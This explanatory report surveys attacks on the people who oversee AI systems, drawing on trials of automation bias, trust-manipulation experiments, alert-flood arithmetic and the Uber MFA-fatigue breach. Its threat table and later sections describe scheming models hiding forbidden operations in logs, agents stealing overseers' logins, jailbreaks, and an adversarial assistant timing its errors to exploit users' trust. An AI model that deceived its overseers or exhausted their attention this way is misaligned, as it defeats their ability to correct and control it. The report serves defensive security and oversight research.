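# Attacks on the Human Operators and Reviewers of AI-Enabled Systems

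## Which people oversee AI systems, and how can an attacker reach them?

Many systems that use artificial intelligence (AI) depend on people to catch their mistakes. A doctor checks a program's reading of a scan, a developer allows or refuses a software agent's next action, and a moderator decides cases referred by an automatic filter. These people reduce the risk of using the system, which also makes them worth attacking. Someone who wants a harmful output to go through can try to defeat the model, or can deceive, wear down, bribe or threaten the person who would have stopped that output.

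An overseer is any person whose judgement an AI-enabled system relies on. The word covers several jobs, at different distances from the running system.

The operator is the person closest to the AI system and acts on its recommendations. For example, a radiologist is an operator when she reads a mammogram with an AI tool's suggested category beside it and decides what goes into the patient's record. An approver permits or refuses an action before the system takes it. For example, an AI agent (a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks with software tools) may stop before it deletes a folder and show its user an approval request, which is a prompt to allow or refuse the deletion.

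Reviewers judge what a system has already produced or flagged. A code reviewer reads an agent's code change before it enters the product. A content reviewer decides whether a post flagged by automated moderation should stay up. Labellers work furthest from the running system. They may compare two answers from a chatbot and mark the better one, and developers then train the next model on many thousands of these marks. A labeller's mistakes can therefore affect how the model behaves, whereas a careless approver lets through a single bad action.

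Lawyers and researchers often define oversight more narrowly. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, defines it as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, typically while the system runs, to keep risks sufficiently low. Labellers mostly fall outside that definition. In the same report, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explains that the European Union's AI Act also uses the term more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. Under the Act, oversight has to happen while a high-risk system is in use, and the overseer must be able to intervene, for instance by stopping the system or overriding its output. The organisation that deploys the system must assign oversight to employees or outsiders with the necessary competence, training and authority. Private end-users have no such duty. These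 narrower definitions matter for legal compliance, but attackers have no reason to target only the people they cover, so the wider definition is the useful one for defence.

### Terms from psychology, security and safety engineering

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence contradicts it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that the bias is most likely to develop when a system performs well, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention to other work. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites a study of 27 radiologists whose accuracy fell significantly when the AI's suggestions were wrong. The briefing adds that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced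 it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signs it.

Alarm fatigue means responding to alerts more slowly, less often or less carefully after many that were false or trivial. It is the opposite of automation bias, in which an overseer trusts the machine's output too readily, and an attacker can exploit either.

Social engineering is getting a person to act against their duty through deception, impersonation or pressure. A familiar example is a fake email from the IT department requesting a password. Bribery is similar, except that the bribed person knows they are violating their duty.

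Security teams track attacks with threat catalogues, which are structured public lists of known attack techniques. The American non-profit MITRE publishes one for AI systems, called MITRE ATLAS, and the software-security foundation OWASP publishes others.

Safety engineers start instead with the harm. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss when combined with a particular set of worst-case conditions in the environment. Losses include death, injury, property damage, pollution and mission failure. Suppose an agent can change live payment records while its overseer is looking at an out-of-date screen. This is a hazard even though nobody has lost money yet, because a loss will follow if the agent makes a harmful change during that time.

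Hazard analysis is the systematic search for such states and the ways they can arise. Leveson (2013) describes its goal as finding the scenarios that lead to hazards "so they can be eliminated or controlled". She writes that traditional techniques are based on reliability theory and were designed for accidents in which a component fails. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), by contrast, is based on systems theory and also finds causes that involve no failure. This difference matters for overseers because, in the payment example, every component may be working to its specification and the overseer may be doing exactly what she was trained to do.

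### Four conditions for effective oversight

To explain how an attack on an overseer works, we first need to know what an overseer needs to be effective. Sterz and colleagues derive four conditions from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it, she knows about both the risk and the action, she is able to carry out the action, and she wants to do so.

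An overseer has causal power if they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An overseer whose stop button is not connected to anything lacks it. Sterz and colleagues call such controls pseudo-options, and an organisation can create them through its rules as easily as through hardware. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

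Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough, though not necessarily everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would do. A control-room operator lacks it if, for example, the system's status display froze an hour ago and still shows a green light.

An overseer has self-control if she can choose any course of action open to her and follow through. As an example of someone who lacks it, Sterz and colleagues describe a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person cannot keep her mind from wandering. Severe lack of sleep has the same effect.

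An overseer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone affected. A racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrides the output wherever it ranks people of colour highly lacks such intentions, even though he has all the power and knowledge the job requires.

On this account, an overseer is effective if and only if she meets all four conditions. The first three also make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so the paper summarizes effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. It treats effectiveness as a matter of degree but doesn't say how much a given setting needs. This omission is a problem for anyone who must certify a system, but less so for someone looking for weak points, who only has to ask which condition would fail first.

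The conditions are distinct but connected. A person often needs self-control before she can use her power or gather knowledge, but the reverse does not hold. Some evidence also suggests that power and knowledge are linked in the overseer's own mind. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had one. These self-reported feelings do not show that such people oversee worse, but they make it plausible that an overseer who has only pseudo-options will also put little effort into understanding the system.

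Intentions are the hardest of the four to secure by design, because more satisfying work can make good intentions more likely but can't guarantee them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) ties the other three to features of a well-designed job, such as mastery, autonomy and a stimulating task, but concedes that designers may be unable to stop a person with conflicting interests or ill will.

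Sterz and colleagues also list everyday circumstances that weaken oversight. Time pressure reduces epistemic access and, in extreme cases where an overseer has only a split second to override, causal power. Exhaustion weakens every condition for effective oversight except causal power. Role conflicts compromise intentions, as when a hiring manager must both pick the best candidates and police the fairness of the selection. Even accountability can weaken oversight, because an overseer who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand if she has no good explanation ready. Sterz and colleagues discuss these as ordinary workplace problems, but an outsider can create such conditions on purpose by manufacturing urgency, adding to a workload, or offering someone a second interest that conflicts with the first.

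### Three points of attack

Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) make that step explicitly in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*. They work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Freiburg, and two of them, Kevin Baum and Markus Langer, also co-wrote the paper with Sterz. They argue that debate about oversight has focused on whether it is effective and neglected whether it is secure. The attackers they consider are criminals seeking a ransom, foreign governments in open or hybrid conflict, and compromised AI agents that try to evade their overseers.

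The method comes from ordinary software security. It treats oversight as if it were an IT application and diagrams the data that flows through it. The overseer, at the center of the diagram, receives operating data from the AI system and sends interventions back. She also receives decision support from a separate oversight IT system, complaints and reports from users, instructions from superiors, and guidelines from an external board. False or hostile material could arrive through any of these five connections.

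The authors next list the properties that need protecting: the three classic goals of computer security (confidentiality, integrity and availability) and the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues. They then go through STRIDE, an established checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For each kind, they ask what an attacker could do and which property would suffer.

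Attacks can target the AI system, the overseer, or the channel and tools that connect them. Eleven of these attacks break one of the four conditions, counting prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input) and other manipulated inputs as one attack.

| Point of attack | Attack | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Prompt injection and other manipulated inputs | Epistemic access |
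| AI system | Poisoned training data or altered model parameters | Epistemic access |
| AI system | A scheming model that performs forbidden operations and hides them in the logs | Epistemic access, and causal power if the model has wide enough rights |
| AI system | An AI agent that obtains and uses an overseer's login | Self-control |
| AI system | A jailbroken model that gains privileges similar to the overseer's | Causal power |
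| Channel and tools | Interception of an overseer's login in transit | Self-control |
| Channel and tools | Overloading or shutting down the oversight IT system | Epistemic access |
| Channel and tools | Overloading the network that links overseers to the AI system | Causal power |
| Overseer | Social engineering to obtain a login | Self-control |
| Overseer | Coercion | Self-control |
| Overseer | Bribery | Fitting intentions |

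("Scheming" is the researchers' word for a model that covertly pursues aims its users do not share, and "jailbroken" describes a model whose built-in restrictions someone has got around.)

Ditz and colleagues ran no experiments, so the table doesn't show how often any of these attacks happens or how well it works. They say that their lists are not exhaustive, because a theoretical model cannot reveal every threat that a real installation would face. They illustrate the categories with a hypothetical eye clinic where an AI tool helps doctors read retinal scans, but they explore only one threat of each kind.

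Some of the paper's classifications are debatable. It counts a stolen login as a loss of self-control because the intruder's actions will look like the overseer's own. But the overseer may be alert, free and honest throughout, so it seems more natural to say that the attacker has bypassed her. The paper describes the case of an AI agent with a stolen login in much the same way, with oversight "completely bypassed". It also places bribery and coercion, a little oddly, under repudiation, which covers prohibited operations that a system fails to track. Its reason is that a corrupted overseer with access to the logs could hide what she did. The awkwardness probably arises because STRIDE describes what can happen to software, and an overseer who is tired, hurried or too trusting does not fit neatly under any of its six headings.

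The paper shows that someone can deliberately cause any of the four conditions to fail. The only attack it lists against fitting intentions is bribery, which requires the attacker to deal with the overseer directly. An attacker can undermine causal power, epistemic access and self-control without contacting her, by attacking the AI system or the channel.

### Attacks on people and attacks on machines

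Half the entries in the table would fit in any computer security textbook, so this report needs a rule for what counts as an attack on an overseer. An attack counts if the system fails because someone attacked a person's perception, judgement, freedom or motive, whether or not the attacker also tampered with the model.

By this test, jailbreaking a model so that it overrides a stop command does not count as an attack on the overseer, because she saw the problem, judged it correctly and pressed the button, but the machine failed. Coercion and bribery clearly count. Stealing a login counts if the attacker tricks the overseer into handing over her password, because he has worked on her judgement, but not if he intercepts it on a badly secured network, even though he gains identical access. An attack that shuts down the oversight IT system counts to the extent that it leaves a person making decisions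 without the information they need.

Manipulated models are the difficult case. In the hypothetical eye clinic, an attacker posing as a patient wears contact lenses that cause the AI tool to misread the scan. If the clinic acted on the tool's output automatically, this would be an attack on the model alone. But a doctor reviews the output before treatment, and she can talk to the patient and look at the images herself. If the attacker needs her to believe the false reading, her judgement is part of the target. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes the general point that a wrong output may be harmless if the operator notices and corrects it, but a plausible and misleading one may have severe consequences if it leads the operator to miss a critical event.

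Some attacks leave the technology alone. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) observes that an attacker who can shape what people see, when they see it and how it is framed may change the outcome without directly defeating any technical control. A test of only the model and the servers would find nothing wrong. *Rethinking Penetration Testing* therefore recommends that testers evaluate the human check as a security control in its own right, whose strength depends on factors such as workload, time pressure, interface design, and whether the operator has independent evidence for challenging the AI.

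## How can an attacker exploit trust in an AI's output?

An overseer of an accurate AI system soon learns that most of her checks find nothing, so she starts checking less, or checking only the cases that look odd to her. This is a sensible use of limited time as long as errors occur roughly at random. But an attacker can cause a wrong output on a case she is unlikely to check, and she will probably let it through.

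Suppose an accounts clerk approves invoices that an AI tool has matched to purchase orders. The matches have been right for months, so she now opens the paperwork only when the sum is large or the supplier is new. Without ever contacting her, a fraudster gets the tool to match a false invoice for a modest sum in a regular supplier's name. The clerk can refuse payment and wants to stop fraud, but she lacks epistemic access because she has no sign that this invoice needs checking.

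The fraudster needs a way to make the tool err and a fair idea of which cases the clerk skips. Researchers have worked almost entirely on the first, technical part. In *Position*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) screened a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples (inputs altered so that a model misreads them) and found nine that engaged meaningfully with human factors. Their keyword and text-similarity filters may have missed some, but that can't explain such a large imbalance.

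### Why a low combined error rate can mislead

A simple safety argument multiplies the AI's error rate by the rate at which the overseer accepts its wrong outputs. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI is wrong in 2% of cases and the overseer accepts 20% of its wrong outputs. Then 0.4% of cases go wrong. Now suppose that an attacker produces a wrong output in 90% of attempts and picks cases where the overseer accepts 60% of wrong outputs. The attacker then succeeds in 54% of attempts.

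| Situation | Output is wrong | Overseer accepts the wrong output | Harmful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | 2% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Attack on a case chosen at random | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Attack on a case chosen because she rarely checks it | 90% | 60% | 54% |

The multiplication is correct in every row, but the safety claim fails because it applies figures from ordinary cases to an attack, as if both errors still occurred at random. The 2% is an average over the cases that normally arrive, but an attacker creates his own. The 20% is also an average, so it can hide categories in which the overseer accepts many more wrong outputs. For example, if a tenth of wrong outputs belong to a category in which she accepts 60%, she has to accept only about 16% of the rest for the overall figure to be 20%. A tester who sampled wrong outputs at random would correctly report 20% and could miss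 that category's higher rate.

Some versions of the argument are weaker still, because they use the error rate of a person working alone. If the AI errs in 2% of cases and an unaided doctor in 5%, both will be wrong in only 0.1% of cases if their errors are independent. But a blurred scan is hard for both of them, and the 5% rate may not apply to a doctor who has seen the AI's answer.

Routine monitoring may not reveal the attack either. The 0.4% is a rate per case and the 54% is a rate per attempt, so ten attempts among 10,000 cases would add about five harmful results to the usual 40. The overall failure rate would rise from 0.40% to about 0.45%, which looks like normal monthly variation.

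### Do qualified people accept wrong outputs?

Most of the evidence on automation bias comes from experiments without an attacker, such as the mammogram study of 27 radiologists mentioned earlier (Dratsch et al., 2023).

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a later randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, while the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors on three of the six cases. Nobody had to use the recommendations, and everyone also had conventional diagnostic resources. About 70% of participants chose to consult the model, according to *When AI Steers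 Clinicians Wrong*, a short summary of the trial in NEJM Clinician.

Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average and those given flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases and the second in 76.1%. These averages include the three cases on which both groups received sound advice. If the whole drop came from the other three cases, it was about 28 points on those.

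The training did not fully protect the doctors. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the trial had 22 doctors in each group and used invented patients, but its direction agrees with the mammography study. The doctors had little chance to build up trust during the trial, because half of the flawed group's cases contained an error, so they must have brought much of their trust with them. A long run of good advice in a real clinic might well increase it.

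The trial shows that trained people with other evidence in front of them will accept some wrong outputs, which the attack depends on. It cannot supply the 60% in the table, because nobody in the trial was looking for cases that the doctors would fail to check. If an attacker's wrong output looks like an ordinary mistake, the trial's results might be a minimum, since an attacker who chooses his cases should do at least as well as chance. But an attacker usually wants a particular result, such as a payment to his own account, which may be more conspicuous than the average error. Studies of natural error therefore give a starting estimate, and the true figure in an attack could be higher or lower.

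### Explanations that make a wrong answer look right

An attacker can make a wrong answer more convincing, without changing the answer itself, by manipulating how the accompanying explanation argues for it. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), Fan, Zhang and Yuan call this an adversarial explanation attack. The attacker can, for instance, tamper with the software that carries text from the model to the user.

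The experiment had 205 participants, recruited from an American university and from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw 40 test questions paired with an AI's answers and short explanations written by a language model. Ten answers were correct and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

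In about 65% of responses, participants gave the explanation itself as their reason for trusting the answer. Wrong answers in this group scored 4.53 and correct ones 4.59, not a significant difference. Participants who relied on their own knowledge were much better at telling them apart, scoring wrong answers 4.47 and correct ones 5.76. Across all responses, correct answers scored 0.37 points higher, so the researchers' main claim, that people trusted the two almost equally, holds only where trust rested on the explanation. The comparison is also slightly circular, because someone who spots a wrong answer is likely to say that she used her own knowledge, which removes her response from the group that seemed unable to tell the difference.

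The results by type of question matter more for the arithmetic above, because they bear on whether an attacker gains by choosing his cases. On easy questions, participants rated their trust in wrong answers at 3.69 and in correct ones at 4.98. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than correct ones. They also trusted wrong answers more in biology and medicine (5.10, against 4.76 for correct ones) and in business, whereas in mathematics, history and law they trusted wrong answers about a point less. Explanations that cited sources or statistics in a neutral tone tended to be trusted most, while those that used flattery or expressed empathy were mostly trusted less. People had the most trouble when answers were difficult to check and the explanation sounded like an expert's.

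However, participants rated their trust but made no decisions. Someone who gives a score of 4.5, just above the middle of the scale, might still check the answer before acting on it. Three quarters of the answers were wrong, so participants had no chance to learn to see the system as usually right, and average trust fell from 4.9 to 4.5 over the session. Fan and colleagues call their estimates a lower bound for more complex settings. But they also concede that trained professionals may respond differently, so it is hard to see how the figures could be a lower bound for hospital doctors, for example.

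### Tampered medical images

A doctor who doubts an AI's reading can look at the scan herself, but this protects the patient only if the scan is genuine. An attacker who alters the scan before either the AI or the doctor sees it can mislead both. Mirsky and colleagues demonstrated this danger in 2019 with tampered CT scans. In such an attack, agreement between the doctor and the AI adds no assurance, and multiplying their error rates doesn't give the chance that both are wrong.

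Later work suggests that doctors can't count on noticing a fake. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a study of AI-generated X-rays. When the radiologists did not know that the set contained fakes, only 41% of them noticed, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). On chest X-rays from the image generator RoentGen, individual radiologists told synthetic images from real ones with 62% to 78% accuracy, and RSNA reports no correlation between accuracy and years of experience. Language models were not a dependable second check, since their accuracy on the same kind of image ranged from 52% to 89%.

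*Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, a summary in the urgent-care journal JUCM, reports that radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both fake and real images. This accuracy is worrying because radiologists who correctly report what a tampered scan shows would give the diagnosis the attacker chose.

The study tested whether people can recognise an image a model generated from scratch, but not whether an attacker could get into a hospital's image archive, or whether a radiologist would catch a small change to a real patient's scan by comparing it with last year's. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how often such an attack would succeed, but they do undermine the assumption that an experienced reader will notice that something is wrong.

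### When to attack

None of these experiments tests the whole sequence, in which trust builds up and an adversary then uses it. *Learning to Lie* (2025) comes closest. Teams of three people answered trivia questions with an AI assistant that they did not know was adversarial. The assistant used a model of how its teammates' trust changed over time to steer the group's decisions and harm the team. It did this effectively both with a trust model drawn from earlier literature and with one fitted to data. Trivia players have little at stake and no professional duty to check the assistant's answers, so the result shows that the method can work but not how well it would work on a nurse or a bank's fraud analyst.

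Each error the overseer discovers lowers her trust in the AI's output, which makes that trust harder for an attacker to exploit. In their 2025 position paper, Fan and colleagues model this with a reliance score. After each case, the new score is a weighted average of the previous score and the latest experience. The overseer accepts the AI's output while the score is above a threshold and decides for herself when it is below.

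In this model, an attacker can cause more errors by waiting. In an example with ten cases, the overseer is wrong 10% of the time on her own, the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and an attacked output is always wrong. If the attacker strikes on the first case, the overseer finds out and handles the other nine herself, which gives 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 expected errors. If he waits until the last case, she relies on the AI throughout, which gives 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8.

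A second attack immediately before the last case would reduce the attacker's total to 2.7, because it succeeds but also alerts the overseer in time for the final attack. He does better with one attack at the start and one at the end, because a run of correct outputs in between can restore her trust. If she starts to rely on the AI again after the fifth case, the total is 3.2. In the researchers' simulations of ten cases, two attacks also did the most damage, and further attacks added nothing or reduced the total.

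Fan and colleagues tested no human subjects, and their simulation draws the person's and the AI's errors independently, the same assumption that made the simple safety argument unreliable. They also assume that an attack never affects the overseer's own judgement, so the model does not cover a tampered scan. The model may also overstate how well defence works, because it assumes the overseer always gets some signal that an output was bad. In many jobs she never learns that she approved a mistake, so an attacker would lose no trust and could repeat the same attack.

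The best time to attack also depends on whether the overseer or the AI is more accurate. Suppose the overseer alone is wrong 20% of the time and the AI 2%. An attack on the first case now leads to 2.8 expected errors, and an attack on the last leads to about 1.2. Most of the harm from the early attack comes from the overseer's own mistakes after she stops using the more accurate AI, so an attacker may have good reason to destroy her trust deliberately.

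### Making people distrust a sound system

A smuggler, for example, benefits if customs officers stop trusting a scanner that would detect his contraband. He could flood them with false alerts, but a few well-chosen errors may also be enough to make them distrust it.

Lu, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, tested which model errors reduce people's trust the most. Earlier research had suggested that people judge a model by whether it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about, so a mistake on an easy case should reduce their trust more. The researchers asked 225 people on Mechanical Turk to identify birds in photographs with help from a model that was 96% accurate. Each participant answered alone, then saw the model's answer and gave a final one.

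The researchers altered five of the first 16 photographs so that the model got them wrong. They chose the five at random for some participants. For others, they chose photographs they predicted people would find easy, based on a pilot study with 179 other people. They left the last ten photographs unaltered, and the model identified all of them correctly, so rejecting any of those answers was a mistake.

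Participants who had seen the model fail on easy photographs agreed with it less often on the final ten photographs than those who had seen it fail on random ones (p = 0.031). The effect was small, and the choice of photographs explained about 2% of the variation in agreement. The difference in reported trust was marginal (p = 0.07), and participants who had seen the easy failures were not significantly less likely to switch to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it. The experiment shows that errors on easy cases do somewhat more damage than errors on random ones, but because every group saw an attacked model, it does not show how much the five errors reduced reliance in total.

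Lu and colleagues then designed a program that uses the advice a person accepts and rejects to estimate their trust in the AI, and attacks only when the expected loss of trust justifies the effort. In simulations, it beat simpler strategies when attacks took moderate effort. When attacks took little effort, attacking every case worked about as well. The researchers either fitted the simulated decision-makers' behavior to the bird experiment or assumed it, so nobody has yet shown that the program works on real people.

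An attacker may be able to undermine trust in an AI without making its output wrong. *DDoD* (Tag, van Berkel et al., 2022) describes a semi-automated car that keeps handing control back to its driver because someone has placed confusing stickers around a city. The paper suggests drivers might lose trust in the system and stop using it. The scenario is hypothetical, but the drivers' reaction is plausible, since a car that constantly hands back control does not seem dependable.

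People sometimes get too little out of a good system even when nobody is attacking it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine. Access to a language model did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model alone outscored them. Some doctors may have dismissed good advice. Others may not have known how to question the model well, which would be a problem of skill rather than trust.

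*Adjust for Trust* (2025) offers more direct evidence that the same people can trust an AI too much at some times and too little at others. In experiments with lay people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses, the researchers gave users reasons for the AI's advice when their trust was low and reasons against it when their trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. A general warning to distrust AI would lower everyone's trust, which might stop the clerk from paying the false invoice but would help the smuggler.

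## How do floods of alerts and approval requests weaken review?

A smuggler can make customs officers more likely to miss his contraband by giving them too much to look at, even if he doesn't change what they think of the scanner. Similarly, a flood of alerts or approval requests can weaken review in four ways. People tend to call the result alarm fatigue, though some of these ways affect even a reviewer who is wide awake.

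First, more alerts can arrive than a team can read, so some go unread however careful the readers are. Second, alert precision, the share of alerts that point to a real problem, can fall, which gives readers less reason to look closely at each alert. Third, repeated approval can become a habit, so that a reviewer taps "allow" before reading the request. Finally, people are more likely to miss a target when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

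These effects often occur together, but they need different remedies. Hiring more reviewers will clear a backlog, but the targets will still be rare. A rest break helps a tired reviewer, but not one who has correctly learned that 99 alerts in 100 are false.

### What a flood does to the numbers

Suppose a bank's AI system screens 10,000 payments a day, of which 10 are fraudulent. It flags 90% of the fraudulent payments and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The bank's reviewers receive 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so alert precision is 9 / 109, or 8.3%.

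In general, if p is the share of cases that are real, d the share of real cases the detector flags, and f the share of harmless cases it flags by mistake, then

precision = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

When p is tiny, precision depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, f, because f applies to almost every case. Perfect detection would raise the bank's precision to only 9.1%, while halving f would raise it to about 15%.

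Now an attacker adds 900 harmless payments that trigger alerts. The detector still flags nine of the ten frauds, but precision falls to 9 / 1,009, or 0.9%. If the team can read 200 alerts a day and takes them in random order, it sees on average about 1.8 of the 9 fraud alerts. The table shows the results for smaller floods.

| Harmless items added | Alerts per day | Alert precision | True alerts the team reads |
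|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 109 | 8.3% | 9 |
| 91 | 200 | 4.5% | 9 |
| 291 | 400 | 2.3% | 4.5 |
| 900 | 1,009 | 0.9% | 1.8 |

The first 91 items nearly halve precision, but the team still reads every alert. Beyond that point, each new item lowers the chance that a true alert gets read. The figures in the last column are for reviewers who never tire and recognise every fraud they open, so real results would be worse. The flood cuts the chance of catching a fraudster who is trying to get a single payment through from 90% to about 18%.

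A manager might respond by telling the team to clear the whole queue. In an eight-hour shift, one reviewer with 200 alerts has 2.4 minutes for each. If the workload rises fivefold, she has less than 30 seconds for each and can clear the queue only by skimming. Raising the detector's threshold would also shorten the queue, but it could hide some real frauds.

The attack is harder than it looks from the arithmetic. The detector flags only 1% of ordinary payments, so the attacker would need to make about 90,000 of them to produce 900 alerts, unless he knows what triggers it. He also benefits if the team reads alerts in random order. If they read the most suspicious alerts first, his decoys must look at least as suspicious as the real frauds, and if the decoys all look alike, a reviewer may be able to dismiss them as a group. The team can also easily notice a ninefold rise in alerts, but they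 still won't know which nine are real.

### Benchmarks from industrial control rooms

Refineries and chemical plants dealt with alarm floods long before anyone used AI to screen payments. The usual benchmarks come from ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of industrial equipment users. In both, an average of about one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable for one operator, and in ISA-18.2 the most an operator can manage is about two every ten minutes. By the common definition, an alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms reach one operator within ten minutes.

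If one person handled all the bank's alerts in an eight-hour shift, she would receive about 2.3 every ten minutes on a normal day and 21 during the attack. The comparison is rough because a plant operator may have minutes to stop a tank from overflowing, while a suspicious payment can often wait. The benchmarks can help identify a worrying review queue, but they do not measure how many alerts a fraud analyst can handle.

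ISA-18.2 also reserves the word "alarm" for signals that require a timely response from the operator. Engineers can therefore reduce a flood by removing signals that never require a response. This is harder with an AI detector, because someone has to read its alerts to learn which are false.

### Why people miss rare targets

Even a reviewer with a short queue can miss a target because targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had participants search for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, a laboratory version of tasks such as screening luggage for knives. Participants were surprisingly bad at finding the tools when they appeared rarely.

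When targets are rare, people typically make fewer correct detections and fewer false alarms, as Cox (2026) explains in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. This pattern suggests that people require stronger evidence before they report a target and give up sooner when they have found nothing.

Some targets are much rarer than others within the same job. About 0.5% of screening mammograms show cancer, but architectural distortion, one marker of possible cancer, appears in fewer than 0.05%. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, examined millions of searches and found that people are especially likely to miss such rare items. A fraud analyst could therefore be good at spotting fraud in general and still miss a type that she sees twice a year.

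The effect also occurs with deliberate attacks. In a simulated clerical job, participants each handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Each person at that rate saw only about three attacks, so the experiment provides little evidence about any individual, but the overall pattern fits the search experiments. A better email filter leaves fewer attacks for people to see, so they may become worse at catching the ones that get through.

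An attacker can lower the proportion of targets by adding harmless items. In the bank example, one alert in 12 was real before the flood and one in 112 afterwards. If this drop led the reviewers to miss a third (an invented figure) of the frauds they opened, they would catch 1.2 a day instead of 1.8.

Some misses may be hasty responses to targets that people did notice. Participants in one search task could catch their own mistakes when they were allowed to correct their last answer. An undo button might therefore let reviewers correct some misses, but not when an approval takes effect immediately. Planting known targets and giving people feedback on them also reduces misses, but the benefit seems to apply mainly to the kinds of target planted.

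### The Uber breach

In the 2022 breach of the ride-hailing company Uber, which did not involve AI, an attacker exploited multi-factor authentication (MFA) by sending repeated approval requests. MFA requires a second proof of identity besides a password. In the simplest version, the system sends a request to the user's phone, and the user taps to approve the login.

According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought a contractor's password on the dark web after malware infected the contractor's personal device. He tried repeatedly to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The requests kept him out until the contractor eventually accepted one. The attacker then accessed other employees' accounts and gained wider permissions on several internal tools. He downloaded some internal messages and invoice information, but Uber found no sign that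 he had reached the systems behind its public apps or its databases of sensitive user information.

Dark Reading's *Uber* adds that the attacker contacted the contractor on WhatsApp, posing as Uber tech support, and told them to accept the request. InfoQ (2022) traces this claim to the attacker, who told a security researcher that he had told the contractor that accepting the request was the only way to stop the notifications. Uber's statement does not mention impersonation, so this part of the story is plausible but rests on the attacker's word.

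If he told the truth, exhaustion is only part of the explanation. The flood also gave the supposed support worker a real problem to solve. A stranger's request to approve a login would normally seem suspicious, but much less so to someone whose phone has been buzzing with unexplained requests.

Uber attributed the attack to people affiliated with Lapsus$, a loosely organised hacking group. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), an official American inquiry, noted that the group included several juveniles yet breached some of the world's best-defended companies. It concluded that widely used forms of MFA were insufficient for most organisations.

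Microsoft observed about 6,000 MFA fatigue attacks a day between July 2022 and June 2023. But attackers often do not need a flood of requests. Weinert (2022), in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, reports that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. If an attacker has 100 employees' passwords and each employee independently has a 1% chance of accepting, sending one request to each gives a 63% chance of at least one approval, without any single employee noticing anything unusual.

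Later data from Cisco Talos, the security research group of the technology company Cisco, support the same conclusion. Users accepted 5% of the 15,000 attacks it recorded from June 2023 to May 2024. Most of those who accepted had received between one and five requests, and very few had received 20 to 50. Attackers may have sent few long floods, so this does not prove that long floods work badly. Requests in the United States peaked between 8 and 9 a.m., when many people were logging in anyway and an extra request would look normal.

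### How number matching helps

Number matching stops a person from approving a login with a single tap. The login screen displays a number that the user must type into the app on her phone, as described in *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022) by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. If an attacker started the login, the number is on his screen and she can't see it. Sending her more requests doesn't help him, because each has a new number that she can't see either.

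Weinert, then Microsoft's director of identity security, says number matching, combined with details such as the login's location, eliminated these attacks in studies at live customer sites. He gives no figures, and Microsoft sells the product, so this is weak evidence for the size of the effect. The mechanism is still convincing. Microsoft later made number matching mandatory for approval requests in its Authenticator app, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks*.

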